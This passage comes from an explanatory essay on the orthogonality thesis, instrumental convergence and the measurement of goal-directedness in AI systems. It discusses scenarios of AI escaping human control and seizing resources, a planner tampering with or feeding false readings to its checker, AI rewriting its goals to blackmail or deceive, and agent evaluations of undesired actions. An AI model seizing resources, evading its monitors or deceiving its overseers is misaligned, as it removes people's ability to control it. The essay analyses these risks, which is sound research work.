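They also consider whether the defender could say that no goal is better than any other, which would leave the machine nothing to discover by reflecting. They complain that nobody who makes the argument states or justifies this assumption. The argument doesn't depend on it, because someone who thinks that a machine could want only paperclips can still think this a terrible thing to want. Häggström, who doubts that there are objective moral truths but argues about ethics almost daily, calls their portrayal "a pretty bad straw man".

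### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström also responds to their four possibilities. He dismisses the idea that a superintelligent agent would be unable to reflect on its goals, since its abilities by definition exceed ours. He also dismisses the idea that it would revise its goals without acting on them, because by an AI's goals he means whatever it acts to achieve. He expects it to think a great deal about its instrumental goals, but he isn't sure how often it would reflect on its final goal, and suspects this may depend on its design. If it did reflect, he thinks it would rarely or never change its final goal.

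Suppose a machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips it would make under each. It expects to make a billion if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches, so it keeps its goal. It may know a great deal about ecosystems and understand why people value them, but this knowledge affects the comparison only if it affects the number of paperclips.

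The same reasoning can occasionally favour changing a goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this reasoning holds under the two classical theories of rational decision, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach partly motivated by the wish to resist blackmail.

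In this example, a machine reflects on its final goal and gives it up, yet all its reasoning serves that goal. Häggström takes this to support the broader claim that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. The example shows that an instrumental reasoner can reflect on its final goals, but not that all reflection works this way. A person who gives up a career because it has come to seem empty doesn't appear to be calculating what would best advance that career.

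The argument also assumes that the machine has a single, stable final goal. Häggström answers Lindenfors that a machine that switched goals never really had paperclips as its final goal, but he concedes that the same assumption makes this answer somewhat circular. If a machine makes paperclips for ten years and then takes up conservation after reading some ecology, he can say that its final goal was always to make paperclips until it found something better. He could redescribe any change of goal this way, so the redescription is not evidence about which kinds of machine are possible or likely.

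He has established that an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal will seldom have a reason to abandon that goal. This answers Müller and Cannon if such an agent could also be highly effective in many kinds of situation. But advanced AI systems may not be agents of this kind. The goals of Wang's systems, for example, can drift without any decision to change them.

### Skill or motive

Much of this disagreement comes from treating reflection on one's goals as a single ability. Suppose the van dispatcher begins to wonder whether punctual deliveries deserve so much of her life. She needs skill to work out what she has given up for them, imagine living differently and weigh the arguments on each side. Her motives matter too, because she has to care enough about the question to begin, and to care less about punctuality afterwards if she decides it doesn't deserve so much.

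Her skill and motive work together because she also cares about her health and her friends, and she can judge punctuality by how much it has harmed them. A machine with several final goals might reflect in much the same way. A machine with only one could analyse its situation just as well, but it would have no other concern to weigh against that goal.

Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily partly because they are confused about what they ultimately want, if they ultimately want anything. He compares a machine's single-mindedness to that of an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison is imperfect because an addict may hate what he is doing, which means his craving overrides other concerns, and the paperclip machine has no other concerns. Still, the addict shows how someone can judge a goal to be bad and keep pursuing it.

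If reflection is only a skill, Müller and Cannon are right to include it in general intelligence, but it doesn't undermine the orthogonality thesis. A machine could criticize its own goal expertly and still keep it, which is why Dung grants that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals but says it might have no motive to change them. If an engineer asked the machine for the strongest case against its goal, an excellent answer would show that it had the skill, but not whether its goal had changed.

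If reflection also includes being motivated by one's conclusions, general intelligence includes a motive as well as skills. The orthogonality thesis may then be false of generally intelligent agents. But the singularity claim would then no longer require general intelligence, because a machine could escape human control with the skills alone.

Müller and Cannon could still argue that no machine could learn to plan, persuade and do research throughout the human world without becoming disposed to give up bad goals. If true, that would be an important discovery about minds, but nobody could make it by examining the meaning of "intelligence".

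### Whether skill at choosing means is enough for danger

An argument for AI risk can use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout and still fail to show that AI is dangerous. Bostrom holds that more resources would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire them without limit. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to help with, or "promote", a goal.

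A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the agent more likely to achieve it. But more likely than what? The comparison can't always be with doing nothing. Suppose that a job applicant will get the job only if he leaves the employer alone. Doing nothing promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore adopts an account that always compares one action with another:

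Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if P(goal | X) > P(goal | Y)

Here P(goal | X) is the probability that the agent achieves the goal if it does X. How alarming a reason is can depend greatly on the alternative being compared. A man called Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, so he has a reason to eat people rather than poison. But that is no reason to avoid him unless those are his only options.

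Bostrom's claim about resources faces the same difficulty. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme amounts of resources is better than acquiring none. This is harmless if agents can usually acquire a moderate amount instead, which Sharadin remarks people could ensure by giving every agent a basic income. The more worrying claim, that extreme amounts are better than moderate ones for almost any goal, is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and acquiring a fortune would defeat the goal of being middle class.

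Sharadin reaches a similar result with another account, in which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. If the goal is to count all the sand, counting one more grain does this. Acquiring a power station doesn't do so by itself, although it may make a full count more likely later.

Bostrom mostly discusses open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of π, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that having vast resources is different from trying to get them, which is difficult and may fail disastrously, so an agent might do better to settle for less.

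Whether a machine would do better by trying to seize resources depends on how much it could gain as well as on its chances of success. Suppose a sand-counting machine can either work quietly with what it has or try to seize the resources it would need to count a thousand beaches.

| Plan | Chance of success | Beaches counted if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Work quietly | 95% | 1 |
| Seize resources | 10% | 1,000 |

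If the machine only wants to count one particular beach, it should work quietly, because that has a 95% chance of success and seizing resources has only a 10% chance. If it wants to count as many beaches as possible and values them equally, it should seize resources, because its expected total is then 100 beaches instead of 0.95. Sharadin's warning about the risks of pursuing extreme resources is therefore less reassuring for goals that an agent can achieve to a greater or lesser degree.

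Modest goals aren't always safe either. Suppose the machine that wanted to count one beach became so capable that seizing resources would succeed 99% of the time, while its quiet plan would succeed 95% of the time. It would then prefer to seize them, unless it could make the quiet plan equally reliable. Whether an agent has a reason to do something dangerous depends on its goal, its abilities and its other options.

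These examples support Sharadin's main conclusion, that skill at choosing means is not enough to make an agent dangerous. With the original odds, two equally skilful machines choose differently because their goals differ. Someone who predicts disaster therefore has to make a claim about which goals the machine is likely to have.

### The version that survives

The argument for AI risk can avoid the change in the meaning of "intelligence" if it uses "effective" throughout, to mean able to achieve one's goals in many kinds of situations.

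1. People may build an AI so effective that they could not stop it from harming them.
2. Being that effective does not guarantee that an AI's final goals are safe for people.
3. Given some of the unsafe goals it could have, its best available plan would be catastrophic for people.
4. People therefore can't infer from such an AI's effectiveness that it will not cause a catastrophe.

This version leaves out general intelligence and the claim that effective agents can have almost any goal. In it, an AI *may* escape human control, whereas in Müller and Cannon's reconstruction it would. The weaker claim is enough because a risk requires only the possibility. Anyone who thinks that reflection would make the machine safe now has to reject the second premise by showing that agents this effective are always disposed to give up dangerous goals.

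Müller and Cannon agree that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. But they deny that this would be superintelligence, and think that controlling it would be a very different kind of problem. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake, and think the question is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

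The conclusion is weaker than Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence. Supporting that claim would require evidence about which goals developers' methods tend to produce, how often those goals are open-ended, and whether the machine would have safer ways to achieve them.

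## Whether the definition makes the orthogonality thesis true by stipulation

Replacing "intelligence" with "effectiveness" keeps the term's meaning the same throughout the argument for AI risk, but a critic can object that the orthogonality thesis then only repeats the definition, and that we can't find out how machines will behave by defining a word. If intelligence is just the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, it hardly seems surprising that it can go with any goals.

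The complaint has some basis. Dung accepts that the thesis presupposes an instrumental understanding of intelligence, on which being able to attain goals doesn't limit what those goals are. Armstrong admits that readers might find the thesis trivial, and that someone who denies there are moral truths might think it too obvious to need defending. He defended it anyway because so many people rejected it. In an earlier draft, he wrote that he was arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He would count the paper a success if it made people with this instinct argue for their view.

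### What the definition leaves open

The goal-achievement definition doesn't mention any particular goal, so there is no contradiction in describing an agent as highly intelligent and interested only in sand. The way minds work might still prevent such an agent from existing, just as the way human bodies work prevents anyone from being two metres tall and weighing five kilograms, even though the definition of height doesn't mention weight. For example, an agent might need to be curious about many things to become good at planning, and that curiosity might always grow into a concern for something besides sand.

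It helps to separate four claims:

1. The description of a highly intelligent sand-counter does not contradict itself.
2. Such an agent could exist in our universe.
3. People could build one.
4. People are likely to build one, or something with an equally worrying goal.

Only the first claim follows from the definition, and each of the first three could be true even if the next were false. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on an AI alignment wiki, treats the thesis as a claim about which agents are possible and says it should be true in practice rather than by definition.

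Someone could just as easily make the thesis false by stipulation if they refused to call an agent intelligent unless its goals were reasonable. Arbital answers that a machine able to surround a star with solar collectors has that power whatever anyone calls it. Likewise, defining intelligence narrowly can't establish that a brilliant agent whose goal is to count sand is possible, so people who use that definition still need an argument about agents.

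### Ideal agents

Armstrong begins with agents that have unlimited computing power. For any measurable goal, the measurement can serve as the reward for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI will do the same kind of calculation whether the reward comes from curing diseases or counting sand. Leike and Hutter's results cast doubt on whether AIXI is the best possible agent, but Armstrong's argument requires only an extremely capable agent that accepts any reward.

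The argument assumes that measuring a goal is the same as wanting it. Suppose a camera on the beach counts the grains that the agent has moved from one pile to another, and the agent gets a reward for each. An agent that wants the reward will play the camera a recording of moving sand if that is easier. The argument shows that an ideal agent could want a high reading on almost any counter, which is different from wanting the sand itself counted. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, say that the makers of such a machine were mistaken about its final goal, which was always the number on the counter.

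Arbital acknowledges the same limit. A computable relative of AIXI can have goals only about its sensory data, and it would be hard to give it a goal about whether the world contains large diamonds. Arbital replies that the thesis requires only one suitable design for each goal, which need not resemble AIXI. This is fair, but it means AIXI can't be the example that proves the thesis for goals about the world.

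In the earlier draft, Armstrong made a broader claim. He treated any goal as equivalent to maximising a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, and concluded that the thesis "seems trivially true" for ideal agents. He noted that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions can count as maximising some utility function. But the stone at the bottom of the pond can too, so we learn little from this about what capable agents can want. The published version refers to measurable goals instead and drops "trivially" at this point.

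Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis trivially true only for an AI that stores its utility function separately and uses the same planning methods whatever the function contains. Engineers could replace "cure diseases" with "count sand" in such a machine. But we can't tell from the definition of intelligence whether anyone can build a highly capable machine this way. Armstrong sets the case aside because neural networks and humans have no separate utility function to replace.

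### From ideal agents to real ones

AIXI can't exist, so Armstrong needs a way to extend his argument from ideal agents to real ones. He imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources and a goal such as counting sand. This agent has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would count sand as well as possible. If it succeeds, a highly capable sand-counter is possible in our world.

The word "if" matters, because even unlimited intelligence can't design something that can't exist. Someone who thinks every efficient agent must come to care about more than sand will say that the designer would fail. Armstrong responds by spelling out what failure would mean. For some goal G, all of the following would have to be true:

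- No efficient agent with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A designer with goal G and unlimited resources could not create one.
- A highly motivated human society could not create one in a million years, and no alien society could either.
- No pattern of training could produce one.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.
- A well-resourced society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so.

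Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. But he says the later ones all follow from the first, so they are not separate reasons to reject it. Similarly, if perpetual-motion machines are impossible, no society could build one in a million years, and nobody treats that as a reason to doubt the laws of physics. But physicists have a well-tested law that rules out perpetual motion, while opponents of the orthogonality thesis have not produced a comparable law about goals. Armstrong's list is a good way to ask them for one.

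The claim about a motivated society does add some evidence, because people can pursue almost anything if the incentive is large enough. Armstrong suggests that a powerful being could motivate a society by promising great rewards for success and destruction for failure. But a society that counted sand to avoid destruction would have survival as its final goal. Its success would show that intelligent beings can count sand very well as a means, and an opponent could still deny that beings who wanted to count sand for its own sake could be so capable.

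Arbital addresses this gap with a thought experiment in which aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. We could easily think about how to make lots of paperclips, and we would still remember to eat and do useful research along the way. Arbital's stronger version of the thesis is that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally advanced agent that makes them for payment.

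This could turn out to be false. Perhaps an agent can keep a pointless final goal only if something stops it from thinking clearly about itself, and this defect also makes it worse at planning. The paid agent wouldn't need the defect, so it would make more paperclips. Arbital accepts that a special difficulty in continuing to pursue paperclips would count against the thesis. An opponent therefore has something to look for, whereas no evidence could count against the thesis if it were true by definition.

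Armstrong tries to close the gap by building the threat into the AI. One part of the AI is a simple checker that measures progress towards G, and the other is a capable planner whose main goal is to survive. The checker erases the planner if progress is too slow. The AI as a whole pursues G, and Armstrong adds that a planner resembling a human would quickly adopt G as its own goal.

This design assumes that the planner can't tamper with the checker. A planner that wants to survive has a reason to disable the checker or feed it false measurements, and the more capable it is, the more likely it is to succeed. The design is therefore more convincing at the human level, where Armstrong uses it, than for a superintelligence.

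### What people could build

Armstrong makes a weaker claim about machines that people could actually build, saying that his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for them but don't prove it. In the version he defends, high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

For human-level AI, Armstrong starts with goals that people have had and suggests ways to extend the range. Engineers could reward a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. Vengeful people already try to frustrate somebody else's plans, and engineers could build an AI with that as its only aim. They could also join two AIs with different goals and have them negotiate a common goal. These methods assume that engineers can change an AI's goals without badly damaging its abilities. Armstrong concedes that another method, adding random errors to the program, would probably make the AI less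 intelligent, though engineers might repair some of the damage.

He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence, because people would have to create one by some process, and that process might be able to produce only some goals. It might exclude large categories of goals, which he calls "incompleteness", or all but a small set, as the convergence thesis claims. Incompleteness would be enough to refute his thesis, but his arguments are stronger against convergence.

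For example, suppose designers with a terrible goal know that AIs tend to become kinder as they become more intelligent. They will do everything they can to keep their own AI from becoming kinder, but convergence implies that they will fail. Armstrong finds this very unlikely, but his argument assumes that determined designers can usually get the goals they want into a machine and keep them there. Many people who worry about AI doubt that designers with *good* goals can do this.

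Armstrong partly answers this by asking why a failure to instil the intended goals should make AIs' goals converge, when mistakes could just as well scatter them over a wider range. He is right that "AIs won't have the goals we want" is no argument for convergence. But the possibility of such failures also weakens his appeal to determined designers, who might fail to instil the goals they intend.

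His oracle argument pairs a human-level AI that could have any goal with a superintelligence that answers its questions. The argument assumes that the oracle will answer whoever asks, but an oracle that disapproved of a plan might refuse to help or give a misleading answer. The argument also depends on what the AI asks. If it asks only about plans it has thought of, the combined system will miss brilliant plans that the AI could not have imagined. An AI whose goal is to count sand could instead ask which plan would count the most, but then the oracle has to do the planning for a goal it may not share. Someone who believes that all superintelligences are moral could therefore accept that oracles are possible but deny that they would answer whoever asks.

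### Exceptions to the thesis

Armstrong's exclusion of goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence covers more than the wish to be stupid. An agent might want to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, or to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it would become. A Gödel statement is a truth that a given system of reasoning can't prove, so the statement the agent has to prove changes each time the agent improves. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) exam 
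ines contradictions that arise from self-reference as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory that Häggström later defended against Müller and Cannon.

A goal can also be too complex for an agent to handle. Armstrong imagines one so complicated that the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. Bostrom similarly says that simple minds may lack the memory and processing power for complex motives. An agent has a goal only if the goal affects its decisions, so storing a description of it in memory is not enough. An essay on justice stored in a thermostat would not give it the goal of justice, because the essay would not affect how it controls the heating.

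Impossible goals are not exceptions to the thesis. An agent could want to disprove a basic rule of logic. Armstrong expects it would quickly see that it had to show logic to be inconsistent, which mathematicians have sometimes tried to do. Arbital's example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No agent will achieve such a goal, but that is because the goal is impossible, and an agent paid to try would fail too.

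A thesis can become trivial if its defenders add a new exception for each counterexample. "Any goal is compatible with intelligence, except those that aren't" would be true but useless. Armstrong avoids this by stating his two exceptions in advance, and neither covers ordinary bad goals. Counting sand, for example, is simple and doesn't refer to intelligence, so Armstrong would have to give up his thesis if somebody showed that no highly intelligent agent could want only that.

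### When an agent gains by changing its goal

An agent usually has a reason to keep its final goal, but Bostrom lists several exceptions. It might discard part of a complicated goal if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also change its goals because other agents care what they are or use them to decide whether to trust it.

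Miller and colleagues develop the last of these cases. They say that an agent with a reason to change its final goal will usually meet three conditions. It expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of what it wants.

In one of their examples, a sand-counting AI wants Alice to let it onto her beach, where it could count 100 million grains. It promises to clean the beach afterwards, which would take time it could use to count 20 million grains elsewhere. Alice foresees that it will have no reason to clean once it has finished counting, so she keeps it out. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that it would hate to break the promise, she will let it in, and it will count 80 million more grains overall.

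An agent can benefit from changes that don't make it nicer. When two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both have made themselves this stubborn, neither gets anything. An AI can also benefit from making itself a more convincing blackmailer, or from making sure it would never give in to blackmail.

An AI can even end up worse off by becoming honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. Suppose the AI loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, attackers ignore what it says and always raid, so it loses 10. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce when the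 castle is strong, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak. It then loses nothing half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 50.

A series of such changes can take an agent a long way from its original goal. In another example, a paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser, and each agrees to value both products equally. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although each change looked worthwhile by the goals it had at the time. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse for paperclips.

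A smarter agent understands such situations better, so its intelligence can affect what it ends up wanting. Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis is false if it means that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal in *every* environment. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it could keep its original goal, but one surrounded by a few other powerful agents would probably change its goal somewhat.

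The pressure would be much greater among many evenly matched AIs struggling to survive. If one gives half its concern to being a good ally, a rival can attract more allies by giving 51%, and the first can respond with 52%. Unless they agree on a limit, they may give up nearly everything they originally cared about. They might all end up with almost the same goals, or with a stable mixture, such as one of aggressive and passive agents.

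These cases don't refute Armstrong's thesis, which is about which agents could exist, not how their goals change. The sand-counter was highly intelligent before it met Alice, and it could have stayed as it was on an empty planet. The cases do show that intelligence and goals can be related among the agents that actually exist, even if almost every combination is possible. They also give little support to the view that intelligence brings morality, because an AI that changes its goals to please those who can help or harm it has no such reason to please people who can do neither.

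### Possible and likely combinations

Critics of the thesis have also complained that its defenders argue for one claim and then use another. The defenders say only that a highly intelligent agent *could* have bad goals when someone challenges them, but they write about the future as though such an agent probably *will* have bad goals, or as though intelligence and goals were unrelated. The claim that they are unrelated is just as different from the claim about what is possible, because it concerns what we should expect to find among real machines.

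The wording of the original papers makes it easy to mistake a claim about which agents are possible for a claim about which are likely. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, and Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals "can freely vary", so a reader may picture a graph with real machines scattered evenly over it. Bostrom's points stand for possible agents. Armstrong argues that intelligence rules out very few goals, but his phrase "extremely little constraint" could also mean that intelligence makes hardly any goal more likely than another, which he doesn't argue.

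Counting the possible goals doesn't show how likely an AI is to have a safe one, because that depends on how its goal is selected. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, of which only 10 are safe for people. If the process that creates an AI picked a goal at random, the AI would have a 1% chance of being safe. If developers instead aimed for the safe goals and succeeded 95% of the time, the chance would be 95%. Similarly, most possible amounts of salt would make a loaf of bread inedible, but bread is usually edible because bakers aim for a particular amount and taste the result.

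Arbital uses the size of the space of possible minds more carefully. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that *some* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true, and a claim that *none* does has as many chances to be false. Arbital points out that this applies to any property. The argument therefore supports the possibility of kind machines as much as sand-counting ones, and it doesn't indicate which people will build.

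As Dung accepted in discussing Railton, the orthogonality thesis could be true even if a superintelligence would very likely be moral, so showing that good goals are likely does not refute it. Nearly all developers might want safe machines and be good at making them, or the easiest route to high intelligence might also produce decent motives. Either would make good goals common without making bad ones impossible. A defender of the thesis cannot rebut such a prediction by repeating that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

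Bostrom says it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only calculates the digits of π than one with human-like values. If so, some combinations of intelligence and goals are more likely than others, and the likelier ones are worrying. But his claim doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis. Whether it is true depends on the methods engineers use, since a goal that takes few words to describe may still be hard to produce by training.

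### What possibility is enough to show

If "this machine is intelligent, therefore it is moral" means that intelligence guarantees morality, then one possible machine that is intelligent and immoral is enough to refute it. In the same way, one possible triangle with unequal sides refutes the claim that all triangles must have equal sides.

The engineer would have nothing to fear from an immoral superintelligence that could exist but that people could never build. She therefore needs Armstrong's less certain claim, which is about machines that people could build. Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers, but Arbital points out that it also supports some optimism, because it implies that a kind AI is possible.

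Someone who says that an intelligent machine will *probably* be moral is making a different claim, and a possible counterexample doesn't refute it. She still has to give the positive argument that Armstrong wanted to force his opponents to give, but so does someone who says the machine will probably be immoral.

### What a forecast needs

To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from an AI with bad goals, a forecaster needs at least three probabilities:

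- A: people build an AI so effective that they could not stop it from causing a catastrophe.
- B: given A, the AI has goals that would be best served by a catastrophic plan, at a time when it could carry one out.
- C: given A and B, it does carry out such a plan.

The chance of a catastrophe of this kind is the product of the three probabilities. The orthogonality thesis bears only on B, and it constrains B little. If the thesis is true of machines that people could build, an AI's intelligence alone doesn't justify setting B to zero, but B could still be 90% or one in a million.

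To estimate B, the forecaster needs to know which goals developers try to produce, how often their methods produce other goals, and whether the developers would notice and correct the mistake in time. She also needs to know whether the AI would keep its goals until it was powerful enough to act on them, since Miller and colleagues describe agents that change their goals, and whether it would have a harmless plan that served its goals equally well. Dung similarly concludes that the case for a significant risk must assume that a superintelligence is likely and that giving it harmless goals is very difficult. He calls both assumptions strong.

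Suppose two forecasters accept the orthogonality thesis and agree that A and C are each 50%. One thinks developers often fail to produce the goals they want and puts B at 40%, which makes the risk 10%. The other thinks developers rarely fail and puts B at 2%, which makes the risk 0.5%. They can't resolve this 20-fold difference by appealing to the definition of intelligence.

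## Whether ability and goals can be told apart in trained AI systems

Forecasting which goals developers' methods will produce requires a way to tell what goals a trained system has. The goal-achievement definition assumes that this is possible, because nobody can measure an agent's success without knowing its goals. A language model has no separate utility function to look up. Engineers usually have to infer both its goals and its abilities from the same behaviour, and a change in either can affect that behaviour in the same way.

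### What counts as having a goal

Armstrong's informal test, whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, works best for agents that usually succeed. Suppose two delivery systems both aim to get every parcel to its address by noon. The first manages this in snow, in heavy traffic and with half its vans broken down, so it passes. The second has the same goal but plans badly, so its parcels arrive at all hours and it fails. An engineer who relied on the test would mistake the second system's lack of ability for the lack of that goal.

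The AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that whether a system has a goal depends on who is observing it. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Sutton's 2016 post *The Definition of Intelligence*, he began with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He then borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better by thinking about the outcomes it brings about than by thinking about its mechanism. A thermostat can therefore have a goal for someone who lives in the house, who does best to think of it as trying to keep the rooms warm, but not for a technician repairing it, who does better to think about its parts.

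Sutton's approach suits people who care about a system's effects. An engineer can treat a system as pursuing a goal if this helps her predict it, without deciding whether it really wants anything. But how much this helps depends partly on the system's ability. Assuming that a chess program is trying to win makes a strong program easy to predict, but it is much less helpful for a program that has the same goal and plays terribly.

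### Scoring a mouse by its choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In its main example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse would give each direction a 50% chance. An observer who thinks the mouse wants the cheese can make a more definite prediction, and the mouse's score is how much this assumption improves the prediction.

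Agents can pursue a goal clumsily, so the second observer shouldn't assume that the mouse is perfect. She considers a range of imaginary mice instead. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the chance that an imaginary mouse heads for the cheese is

e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β))

Here β (beta) measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. The chance that it does so is 50% when β is 0 and 80% when β is about 0.69, and it approaches 100% as β increases. The observer picks the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real mouse's choices. She takes the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice, averages the results, and subtracts the average that random guessing would give.

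- A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19
- A mouse that always finds it: 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69
- A mouse that finds it half the time: −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well.

The mouse may have scored 0.19 because it badly wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell, or because it has a good sense of smell but doesn't care much about the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that measures of this kind don't separate being directed at a goal from being able to reach it. The problem is harder when there is a second mouse. If it sees the first one walking away from the cheese, it can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or is bad at following a scent.

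The measure also doesn't reliably separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose a system can affect which parcels arrive only by affecting which vans leave the depot loaded. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that such a system must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the loading as towards the deliveries. An observer therefore can't tell from a high score for loading whether the system wants the parcels to arrive or wants loaded vans for their own sake.

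Easy goals are hard to identify for a different reason. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a small grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy was to walk to the nearest goal squares, so the agent appeared to be pursuing only those. Its goal-directedness score for the true, broader goal fell as the task became easier, even though it still acted optimally, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent is trying to succeed.

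Like the stone at the bottom of the pond, any predictable system looks purposeful if an observer scores it on its own responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They instead look only at effects beyond the system's own actions. Kosoy addressed the same problem by penalizing complicated goals.

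Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such repair will be enough, because goals can always be described more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Sutton could accept most of this, since he already made goals depend on the observer. The engineer can still test particular descriptions against each other. If she replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse runs just as fast, it probably didn't want cheese in particular. Each such test rules out some descriptions, but others will always remain that differ only in situations she hasn't tried.

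### Able but not trying, or trying but unable

Suppose two systems check computer code for faults, and each finds 30% of them. The first could find 90% but searches properly only a third of the time. The second always searches properly but can find only 30%. An engineer should treat them differently despite their equal scores. More training in finding faults might greatly improve the second system, while the first already has the skill and needs an incentive to use it.

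The difference between being unable to do a task and not trying matters more when the task is harmful. A system that failed to break into a computer because it didn't try may succeed as soon as breaking in would serve one of its goals, whereas a system that lacked the ability may succeed only after an upgrade.

An AI agent's behavior can sometimes show what it is attempting even when it fails. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and issuing commands. It scored each agent on blind goal-directedness, the tendency to press on with a task regardless of whether it is safe or even feasible, and separately on completing the undesired actions. The small models Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B scored 84.4% and 88.8% for blind goal-directedness, above the average of 80.8% for all the models, but only 21.1% and 17.7% for completion. They apparently attempted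 the undesired actions but often lacked the ability to complete them, so their low completion scores don't show that they are safe.

This method works when the steps of a failed attempt reveal its aim. It is less helpful when a system does nothing, or does the assigned task badly for no obvious reason.

### How fully language models use their abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by measuring ability first. They define a model's goal-directedness as its tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a goal that someone gives it. Their formula compares three levels of performance:

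goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (best possible with its abilities − random)

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose two models have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and random choices give towers of 15 cm on average. The first model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of 16 cm, so it scores 0.5. The second measures so badly that it could reach only 15.8 cm, but it does reach that height, so it scores 1. The second model scores higher, even though its towers are shorter, because it makes fuller use of its abilities.

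The experiments used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. In a third, it also had to build the two towers, but one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work. The last task combined all these difficulties.

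Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on parts of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it only to measure the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size, chose the two blocks that looked tallest, and stacked them. The average tower height over 10,000 simulations was the height the model should have reached if it measured as carefully during the full task as it did when measuring was its only task.

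They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task and subtask. Most models performed worse than their abilities allowed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have been fully goal-directed within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

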